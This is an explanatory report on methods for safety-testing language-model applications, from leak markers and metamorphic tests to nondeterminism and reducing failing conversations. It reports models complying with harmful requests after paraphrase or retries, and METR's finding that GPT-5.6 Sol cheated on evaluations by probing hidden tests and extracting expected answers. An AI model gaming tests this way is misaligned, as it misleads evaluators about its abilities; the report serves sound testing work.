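### Planting markers to detect leaks

To find out whether an assistant leaks private data, a tester can plant a random string in the data and search the assistant's answers for it. For example, the tester adds the reference number 7f3a9c1e5b2d8046 to the record of an invented patient, then questions the assistant while logged in as someone else. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible 16-digit hexadecimal strings, so the assistant will not produce the right one by accident. If the string appears in an answer, the assistant has disclosed text from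 the record. The same string would be harmless in an answer to the patient, so the test has to specify who is asking.

The assistant may have leaked something even if the string does not appear. It could reveal the patient's diagnosis without the reference number, or give the number with a space between every two digits. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, by IMDA (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that rule-based checks can miss alternative spellings and paraphrases. The tester can catch more leaks by planting an invented drug name in the diagnosis itself and by searching for encoded copies of each marker. IMDA also points out that public benchmarks cannot cover data leaks, because the sensitive data differs between applications. Testers therefore have to plant their own markers.

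### Comparing related inputs

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. It lets testers find errors without knowing the correct output for any of the inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzing program that uses a similar idea to test a data-compression library. The program calculates a checksum for some data all at once and again piece by piece, and reports a fault if the results differ. Few fuzzing programs check results in this way. Qian and colleagues inspected 1,068 fuzzing programs in OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, and found that 64% relied on crashes alone.

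Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

R_i(x₁, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(x_n))

where f is the model, R_i is the relation between the inputs and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered that the sentence neither followed nor contradicted the other, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did follow. At least one answer must be wrong, and the test can report a fault without determining which.

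In a safety test, R_i might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o "the model refuses both requests or neither". If the model refuses to write a doctor's note but complies when the tester rewords the request, it fails the test, even if the tester has not decided whether the note is harmful. Testers can look for discrimination by changing the group mentioned in a request, and for gaps in safety training by translating the request. But a model that writes the note for every version of the request passes, so these tests cannot detect harmful outputs that the model produces consistently.

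Random sampling complicates the comparison. If the model writes the note 10% of the time for both wordings, a single run of each will give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The tester should therefore run each wording many times and compare the failure rates. If the output is free text, a judge usually still has to decide whether the model complied. A metamorphic test therefore avoids judging meaning only when the output is something like a refund amount or a tool call.

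### Detection and false alarms

Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests of three models on ordinary language tasks, and on average 18% raised an alarm. They checked 937 alarms by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on language in general. They also report that the tests found 11% of the failures that tests with labelled answers had missed.

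The alarms were far less reliable in a safety study. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) started with 97 requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. A program generated variants by replacing words with near-synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, switching between "I" and "someone", paraphrasing, or changing the group mentioned. Filters removed variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural or too different from the original, and the researchers selected 1,836 of the rest.

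They sent these variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had both refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three trained classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal. In 312 cases, the classifiers labelled the response to the original as a refusal and the response to the variant as compliance. Three researchers read all 312 cases and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%, as real compliance with a request that still had its harmful intent.

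The difference in precision comes mostly from the base rate of real faults. Moshood and colleagues had 293 false alarms in 3,672 pairs of requests, or 8%. If the 937 alarms that Cho and colleagues checked were typical, about 7% of their tests were false alarms. But real faults made up about 11% of Cho and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.5% of Moshood and colleagues' pairs.

The 19 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the researchers checked only the pairs that raised an alarm. Some of the 19 may also be debatable. In the example that Moshood and colleagues describe in most detail, the original request asks for the most offensive slurs the user can use against black people, and Claude refuses. The variant asks what slurs "will be used" against Asian Americans, and Claude lists some, and did so again in all four repeat runs. The researchers count this as the same harmful request with a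 different group, but a cleaner test would change only the group. The variant also no longer mentions that the user wants to use the slurs, so Claude may have responded to that change instead.

Translation changes every word, so it should leave even more room for false alarms. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that the safety label differed between languages for about 90% of prompts. Any single translation may change the label much less often. If each of ten translations independently matched the English label 80% of the time, at least one would differ for 89% of prompts. Inconsistency also varied widely between models. *IndicSafe* measures it by the entropy of the labels across languages, which is 0 if all agree and 2 if they are evenly split among four categories. The average was 0.51 for Grok 3 and 1.35 for a small Mistral model.

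### Comparing two versions of a model

A differential test gives the same inputs to two programs that should behave alike and reports any differences. Developers can use it to compare an updated model with the previous version. Suppose a new version of an agent calls "delete_file" in 11 of 200 runs of a test, while the old version did so in 2 of 200. If the two versions were equally likely to delete files, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. So the update probably changed the agent's behaviour, and someone should read the 11 runs.

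The comparison does not show which version is right. The old agent might have been failing to delete files when users asked. A differential test also cannot detect a harm that both versions cause equally often. Mughal and Bilal note that the strength of such a test depends on how independent the two programs are. Two versions of a model usually share much of their training data, so they are likely to share many faults. A model from another company may have different faults, but people will also have to sort through many harmless differences.

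### When a model writes the checks

Writing assertions by hand takes time, so developers increasingly use language models to write them. The review by Mughal and Bilal covers 83 studies in which models wrote or acted as oracles for ordinary software. Sixty discuss hallucination, which here means that the model's output specifies behaviour the software does not have. Weak or missing assertions are discussed in 38 studies, flakiness (tests that give different results on the same software) in 20, and assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour in 11.

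These are counts of studies, not measures of how often each problem occurs. The 60 include studies that only mention hallucination as a risk, and only 44 observed it in their own results. Weak assertions may be more common than the count suggests, because a test that checks too little passes. The surest way to find a weak assertion is to introduce a fault on purpose and see whether the test fails, but only 13 studies evaluated their oracles that way. A common safeguard is to run each new assertion on software known to be correct and discard any that fail. This removes assertions that are too strict but keeps weak ones, since an assertion that accepts everything always passes.

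In an experiment by Qian and colleagues, three models wrote 3,475 metamorphic relations for ten fuzzing programs, and the researchers judged 77% of them applicable.

Testers can introduce faults into safety tests too. Before relying on the check for the tax file, they can delete the file themselves and confirm that the check fails. They can also paste a planted marker into a harmless answer and see whether the search finds it.

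### When an exact check is wrong

Even professionally reviewed tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a fault, and its solution is accepted only if it passes hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem when OpenAI compiled the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

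In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the problem description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

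The engineers examined only problems that o3 often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may differ from 59.4%. If the other 362 problems were all sound, it would be 16%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since a model would tend to pass problems with such tests.

Flawed tests can reward a model for having seen the answer. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model without that memory would have had to guess the parameter.

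A correct test can also mislead if the model finds a way around the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

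The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

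In a safety test, cheating may be what the tester wants to find, but a check on the final result cannot distinguish an honest solution from one obtained by cheating. A structural assertion could catch a known trick, such as opening a forbidden file, but a person or a judge has to read the run and compare it with the rules of the task to recognise a new one.

### Dividing the work with a judge

IMDA recommends rule-based checks for criteria that are objective and verifiable, and prompted judges or trained classifiers for those that need interpretation, with experts reviewing a sample of the judges' verdicts. A shop that tests an assistant with access to email and refunds might divide its requirements like this:

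| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| No refund over $100 without approval | State check on the test accounts |
| No email to anyone except the customer | Structural assertion on the recipient |
| No data from other customers | Search for planted markers, plus a judge |
| The same refund whatever the customer's name | Metamorphic test on the amount |
| No abuse or dangerous advice | Judge |

The judge should read every answer, including those from runs that pass all the exact checks, because an assistant can abuse a customer while issuing the correct refund. People should also read some of the passing runs to look for cheating. If every version of the assistant fails an exact check, they should investigate whether the check is wrong.

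The shop should report the results of each check separately. Suppose a planted marker leaks in 20 of 10,000 test conversations, and the judge wrongly flags 400 harmless ones. If leaks double after an update, a separate count of leaks would rise from 20 to 40, but a combined count would rise only from 420 to 440, which the shop could easily dismiss as chance.

Exact checks can also help to test the judge. The 20 conversations with a leaked marker are known failures, so the share the judge flags as leaks is a rough estimate of its recall that needs no human labels. The estimate will probably be too high for leaks in general, since a copied reference number should be easier to spot than a paraphrased diagnosis.

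## Experiments on rerunning the same prompt

A tester has to rerun a prompt to find out whether a failure recurs. The same prompt often produces different texts, even when the tester sets the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks its highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the text

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both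 orders give about 1.0043.

A model adds up thousands of products to compute each token's score, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs run small programs called kernels, which each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes varying results for the same prompt to changes in how many requests the server processes at once. The kernels that generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given size of input, but that order can change when the number of requests changes. People often blame the GPU's many cores instead, because they may finish in an unpredictable order, but the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

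Servers group requests into batches to save time. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may divide each sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. This changes the rounding. Users can't control how many other requests arrive at the same time, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

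These differences rarely matter when one token is much more likely than the others, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two are close. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different system configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model writes "know" in one run and "have" in the other, and each run then continues from a different text.

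Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They tested four models on NVIDIA and Huawei hardware, and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those near 0 or 1. This is roughly what the temperature formula predicts. At temperature 1, a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about

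p(1 − p)δ

If the score changes by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1 percentage points. A tester who can see the token probabilities can therefore use a single run to find where an answer might change. If a refusal opens with "Sorry" and that word had a probability of 99%, the next run will probably open the same way, but at 52% it could easily open with "Here".

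After one token changes, the rest of the text usually changes too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again to a server that batched them. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched again.

### One prompt run a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

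The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The experiment used only one prompt, but such a complete change is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

So a prompt can have a failure probability between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0. If the harmful text followed only from a rare branch like "New York City", the model would write it in under 1% of runs. The probability also depends on how busy the server is. Requests sent to a quiet server may all run at the same batch size and give the same text, which is another reason to spread runs over time.

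### The effect of precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware affects a model's accuracy. They tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and two ordinary chat models. Each model solved mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of mathematics contest problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

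The 9.15-point figure was the most extreme result, and AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The texts varied far more than the accuracy did, because different chains of thought often reach the same answer, just as refusals can be worded differently. In BF16, the model's responses to over 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

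On AIME'24, accuracy varied more for the reasoning models than for the chat models, whose standard deviations were below 2 points. Near-ties have more chances to occur in longer texts. Averaging over random samples reduces this variation. At a temperature of 0.7 in BF16, the models' average accuracy on MATH500 over four runs had a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points across configurations.

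### Making a model repeat itself

Testers who run an open model on their own hardware can avoid the effects of batching by processing one request at a time, but this is slow. Batch-invariant kernels allow batching, though they cannot always divide the work in the fastest way. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the company's best deterministic version.

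LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode that builds on these kernels. Gond and colleagues found that this mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large sets of requests. It also slows every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. With 11 requests running at once, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode.

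Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42, a system that adds this work only for requests that need it. The server writes a group of tokens, perhaps 64, with its usual fast kernels. The same model then checks the group in a second pass, always with the same input size, so the order of addition never changes. The check is fast because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. If the second pass produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. At the first mismatch, the server keeps the token from the second pass, discards everything after it and continues from there.

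With LLM-42, the server produced 911 tokens per second when one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. When every request needed one, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. Larger groups are more efficient to check but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test with groups of 32, the server recomputed about 7% as many tokens as it delivered; with groups of 256, it recomputed 46% as many. LLM-42's designers made all these measurements themselves, on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

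Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to change, but they can still change. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. They propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

The best method depends on which hardware and software the tester will use to repeat the answer. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same text on one combination of hardware and software, but a different GPU or software version may change it. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, FP32 kept most answers the same on two types of GPU, but it doesn't guarantee the same text.

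Deterministic software can also repeat answers at higher temperatures. SGLang's deterministic sampler calculates its random numbers from the seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text. A tester who records the seed can reproduce a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 runs. To estimate how often the model gives harmful answers, the tester has to use a different seed for each run, because 20 runs with the same seed count as only one observation.

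### What hosted services offer

Users of hosted models have much less control. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, said the service would make a "best effort" to return the same output for the same seed and settings. The service also returned a fingerprint that changed when OpenAI altered its infrastructure. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns in *reproducible output* that answers may vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that it is deprecated in the older one.

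According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 now return an error if they set a non-default temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default temperatures in November 2026.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed usually cannot remove the variation caused by how a hosted service batches and routes requests. With an agent, a single different token can also lead to a different tool call, and a seed cannot keep a web page or a database the same between runs. Testers who need an agent's run to repeat exactly can replay recorded results without calling the model.

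Researchers can still estimate failure probabilities for Claude Opus 4.8, even though they can no longer control its temperature. Users get the default settings too, so repeated runs at those settings measure how often users will encounter failures.

### How often safety verdicts flip

A safety tester who reruns a prompt can ignore changes in the answer's wording unless they change the verdict. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the verdict changes in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and collected 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

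Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. The next table shows this share for the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

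On average, just over half of the increase between temperatures 0 and 1 had occurred by 0.3. At temperature 0, the text changed much more often than the label. Qwen 2.5's text differed across the five runs for 82.4% of the requests, but the labels differed for only 9.2%.

These flip rates mean little without the number of runs, because more runs give an unusual label more chances to appear. The rates also depend on how partial compliance is labeled. With partial compliance as its own label, an average of 24.9% of the requests flipped over all 20 answers across the four models. The average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The last figure is the relevant one for a tester who cares only about full compliance.

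Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index for each request:

SSI = max(n_c) / N

where n_c is the number of answers with label c and N is the total number of answers. If a request gets 12 refusals, five partial answers and three full ones, its index is 12/20, or 0.6. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which was true of 7% to 12% of requests, depending on the model.

The index does not measure safety, because a model that complied every time would score 1. Gemma had the highest average index, 0.965, but refused least often, in 78.5% of its answers. Qwen 3 refused in 92.5% of its answers but had a lower average index, 0.938.

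### Copyright requests

Larsen used keywords to sort the requests by subject and found that instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Requests that didn't involve copyright were unstable far less often. In Larsen's main analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, about 125 of the 876 requests were unstable. If the keyword analysis used the same labels, about 100 of those were copyright requests, and only about 3% of the other requests were unstable. This estimate is rough, because the figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132 unstable requests, more than the total of 125.

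Larsen suggests that the model's answers may vary because its training gives no clear rule for reproducing copyrighted text. But these answers may also be hard for the judge to label. In Zhang's comparison of 12 judge prompts, most of the disagreement was about copyright. Developers concerned mainly with weapons or self-harm can't assume that a quarter of those requests will change label when rerun.

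### How many repeats Larsen recommends

To find out how many runs a tester needs, Larsen checked how often the label from a smaller number of Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched the majority label of the full set. One answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, where three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when mixing temperatures.

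The test cannot show that five runs are enough, because the majority label from five runs always matches itself. The majority label also hides failures that occur in fewer than half of the runs, so Larsen's advice suits testers who want to know how a model usually responds. Finding rare failures takes many more runs, as the formula for repeats shows.

In Larsen's data, a user could also find some of the failures easily by trying again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts needed to get full compliance was two. Twenty runs would miss many requests that fail well under 5% of the time, so the 454 combinations mostly represent the more frequent failures.

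### Separating the model from the judge

Some of these flips came from the judge. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. They would have agreed on about 71% by chance, because both labelled most answers as refusals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62.

The judges agreed much less about full compliance. Llama 70B gave that label to 1,955 answers and Claude Haiku to 2,915, but only 1,417 answers got it from both. The flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B also depended on the judge. It was 32% with Llama 70B and 27% with Claude Haiku.

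When Larsen kept only answers the judges agreed on, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge noise. Removing disagreements may also remove borderline answers that show real variation in the model, and errors that both judges make remain in the data.

Identical texts provide a cleaner test, because any change of label must come from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text all five times for 643 requests, and the judge, Claude Haiku, gave mixed labels for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text all five times for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise.

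The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, its inconsistency would produce about 51 flips for Qwen, with a 95% interval from about 27 to 94. That interval includes 81, the number of flips Larsen observed. But the 154 requests may not be typical, so the judge's share remains uncertain. For Llama, the same calculation attributes only one or two of about 45 flips to the judge.

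Claude Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent. Testers could lower the judge's temperature where the service allows it. They could also store the label for each text and reuse it if the text reappears, which would have removed all nine of those flips. Storing labels does not help when the texts differ slightly, so testers also need to measure the judge's noise by having it label each saved text twice.

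Suppose a judge uses two labels and makes random errors at the same rate on every text. If o is the share of prompts whose label changes between two runs, and j is the share of texts whose label changes when the judge reads them twice, the share of prompts on which the model's behaviour changed is

d = (o − j) / (1 − 2j)

For example, if 10% of prompts change label between runs and 3.6% of texts change label when the judge reads them a second time, the model's behaviour changed on about 6.9% of prompts. The formula does not correct errors that the judge repeats on every reading.

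### Other measurements and larger models

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, reran the same model under the same conditions at temperature 0. The reruns reproduced between 12% and 58% of responses exactly, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped.

These rates roughly agree with Larsen's 5% to 12% after adjusting for the number of runs. They appear to compare two runs, while Larsen's compare five. If four of five answers share a label and the fifth has another, two answers chosen at random will differ 40% of the time. Larsen's rates would therefore correspond to about 2% to 5% for two runs, or somewhat more if some requests split more evenly.

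In the study of encoded prompts, flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and the largest change in its main comparison was 0.01. Numerical variation may therefore have little effect on a model's average refusal rate. It matters more to a developer who tracks individual prompts, because a harmful answer could disappear when the prompt is rerun, even if the model hasn't changed.

Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more flip as often. The Feynman experiment shows that a much larger model can also write different texts at temperature 0, but it did not test refusals. Larger models would flip less often if their probabilities of refusing were closer to 0 or 1. Models that reason at length before answering could flip more often, because their longer texts have more places where a near-tie could change the outcome.

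## Turning one harmful output into a regression test

Suppose a company offers a writing assistant for small businesses. Its policy forbids the assistant from writing reviews that pretend to come from customers. In her ninth message to the assistant, a café owner asks for "one more like that, from someone who came on Sunday". The assistant invents a customer and writes a five-star review in her name. A judge flags the answer, and an employee who reads it agrees that it breaks the policy. The employee then reruns the last step 20 times, with the rest of the conversation unchanged, and gets six fake reviews. The failure probability is therefore about 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%. The company now wants a test to run on every later version.

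### What the record must hold

| What to record | What the tester cannot do without it | What a hosted service may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, the system prompt and the template | Send the same input again | The template and any instructions the provider adds |
| Exact model version | Tell whether the model has changed | The version, if the name points to whichever is newest |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Rerun under the same conditions | Control of these settings |
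| Serving software, hardware and precision | Reproduce the exact text | Usually all of it |
| Output tokens and their probabilities | See where the answer could have gone another way | Often the probabilities |
| Judge's version, prompt, threshold and score | Tell a change in the judge from a change in the model | The exact version, if the judge is hosted too |
| Human label and the rule it applies | Check the judge | Nothing |
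| Number of runs and failures | Tell whether later clean runs mean anything | Nothing |

The system prompt is the set of instructions the company gives the assistant before each conversation. The template is the format the software uses to join all the messages into one text for the model.

The record must also include the assistant's replies, because later messages often depend on earlier outputs, as Dobslaw and colleagues point out. If the tester saves only the owner's messages and generates new replies, the owner may ask in her seventh message for a change to a sentence that isn't in the new replies. If the assistant uses tools, the tester would have to save the tool results as well.

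### Shrinking the conversation

Most of the conversation probably has nothing to do with the fake review. A shorter case is easier to understand and more likely to cover other conversations with the same fault. In 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 bug reports to simplify, and asked volunteers to do it by hand. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the work with an algorithm called ddmin, a form of delta debugging:

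1. Split the input into two parts and test each alone. If one still causes the failure, keep it and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test what is left. If the failure remains, discard the removed part for good and continue with the others.
3. If no removal preserves the failure, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single unit and the failure needs all of them.

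In the café case, a unit could be one of the eight earlier exchanges, each a message and its recorded reply. The tester always keeps the system prompt and the last message, after checking that these alone do not produce a fake review. If the failure needs exchange 3, where the owner asks for everything in a customer's voice, and exchange 6, where the assistant corrects the spelling of a real review, then neither half of the conversation reproduces it alone, and neither does any of the four pairs of neighbouring exchanges. But the failure remains when the tester removes exchanges 1 and 2, then 7 and 8, then 4, then 5, which leaves exchanges 3 and 6 after 16 different tests.

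Some tests have no clear result. Without exchange 6, for example, the assistant may ask what "like that" means. Hildebrandt and Zeller call such a test unresolved. In that case ddmin puts the removed part back, as it does when the failure disappears.

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, recommend making the reduction of failing inputs part of automated testing. Their algorithm, ddmin, cut a sequence of 95 user actions that crashed Mozilla to three, and 896 lines of a web page to one. For an input of n units, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests, or at most 2 log₂ n if one unit always causes the failure by itself.

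The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single unit makes the failure disappear, though removing two at once might not. Suppose the owner had asked for formal letters in exchange 4 and written "forget my last message" in exchange 5. Without exchange 5, the assistant would write a letter, and without exchange 4, it would disregard the instruction in exchange 3 instead. Removing both would preserve the failure, but ddmin might never try that.

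Recent work applies delta debugging to other parts of a prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to reduce the number of worked examples, and *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions of an agent's skills. *SkillReducer* assumes that the check is monotone, meaning that adding units to a failing set never stops the failure. Under this assumption, a 1-minimal result contains no smaller failing set. Conversations can easily violate it, because adding a message such as "forget my last message" may stop the failure.

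### When the check is random

The basic algorithm assumes that the same input always gives the same result. If the assistant writes the fake review in only 30% of runs, a tester who runs each candidate once will wrongly reject a valid reduction 70% of the time. If the tester runs each candidate up to eight times and accepts it when any run produces the fake review, this falls to about 6% (0.7⁸). But the café case needs four valid reductions, so there is still a 21% chance of missing at least one. With up to 13 runs per candidate, that chance falls to about 4%. The whole reduction then takes about 170 runs, because the 12 invalid candidates need all 13 runs each, while the tester can stop running each of the four valid ones at the first fake review.

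This rule can also accept a shorter case that is much harder to reproduce than the original. If removing an exchange cuts the failure probability from 30% to 5%, at least one of 13 runs will still fail about half the time.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, avoid this by comparing failure rates. They worked with simulations of lifts and of a small robot, which behave differently from run to run. By default, they run each candidate 30 times and use a statistical test to check that it fails about as often as the original. A second test checks that the failures have similar characteristics. They also developed a version meant to need less computation, which runs each candidate once and keeps reducing while the failure appears. When the failure does not appear, this version makes the 30 runs and, if necessary, goes back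 through earlier candidates until one passes the full check. It had a lower median running time than the default in all nine scenarios, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

The reduced inputs also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs give random variation more chances to change the outcome. The same could be true of conversations, but some failures depend on how a conversation develops. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long conversations, took cases that agents consistently failed and put all the user's information into one prompt. Many of the failures disappeared. In some of the original conversations, agents had accepted growing demands one at a time, but they were more likely to notice the problem when they received all the demands together. The tester should therefore delete messages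 without merging the rest. The tester may also be able to delete the assistant's earlier replies, since *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a finding that this sometimes does not make a conversation worse.

Because the reduction favours candidates that happened to fail, the tester should measure the final failure probability on new runs. If the short café conversation produces a fake review in 20 of 50 new runs, the estimated failure probability is 40%.

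### How a judge can misdirect the reduction

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. A candidate that no longer produces fake reviews still has a 41% chance of getting at least one flag in 13 runs. With 12 such candidates, the tester is almost certain to accept at least one by mistake.

From then on, the reduction keeps whatever text makes the judge flag the output. If the judge always flags answers that mention five stars, ddmin could end with a request for a sign about the café's hygiene rating. That request would "fail" in every run without producing a fake review, so it would look like an excellent test case. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on a system for translating old computer programs, describes a similar problem with crashes. If the check tests only whether the program still fails, the reduction can end with a short input that makes it fail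 for a different reason.

A person can prevent this by reading each flagged answer before the tester accepts a reduction. In the café case, that means reading about ten answers, of which four are fake reviews and six are false alarms.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ddmin with a trained classifier as the judge, though it looked for harmless requests that models refuse. The program removed sentences first, then words, and reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". Reducing a prompt took an average of 14 calls to the model, all at temperature 0. People checked 400 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 394, so false alarms probably affected few reductions.

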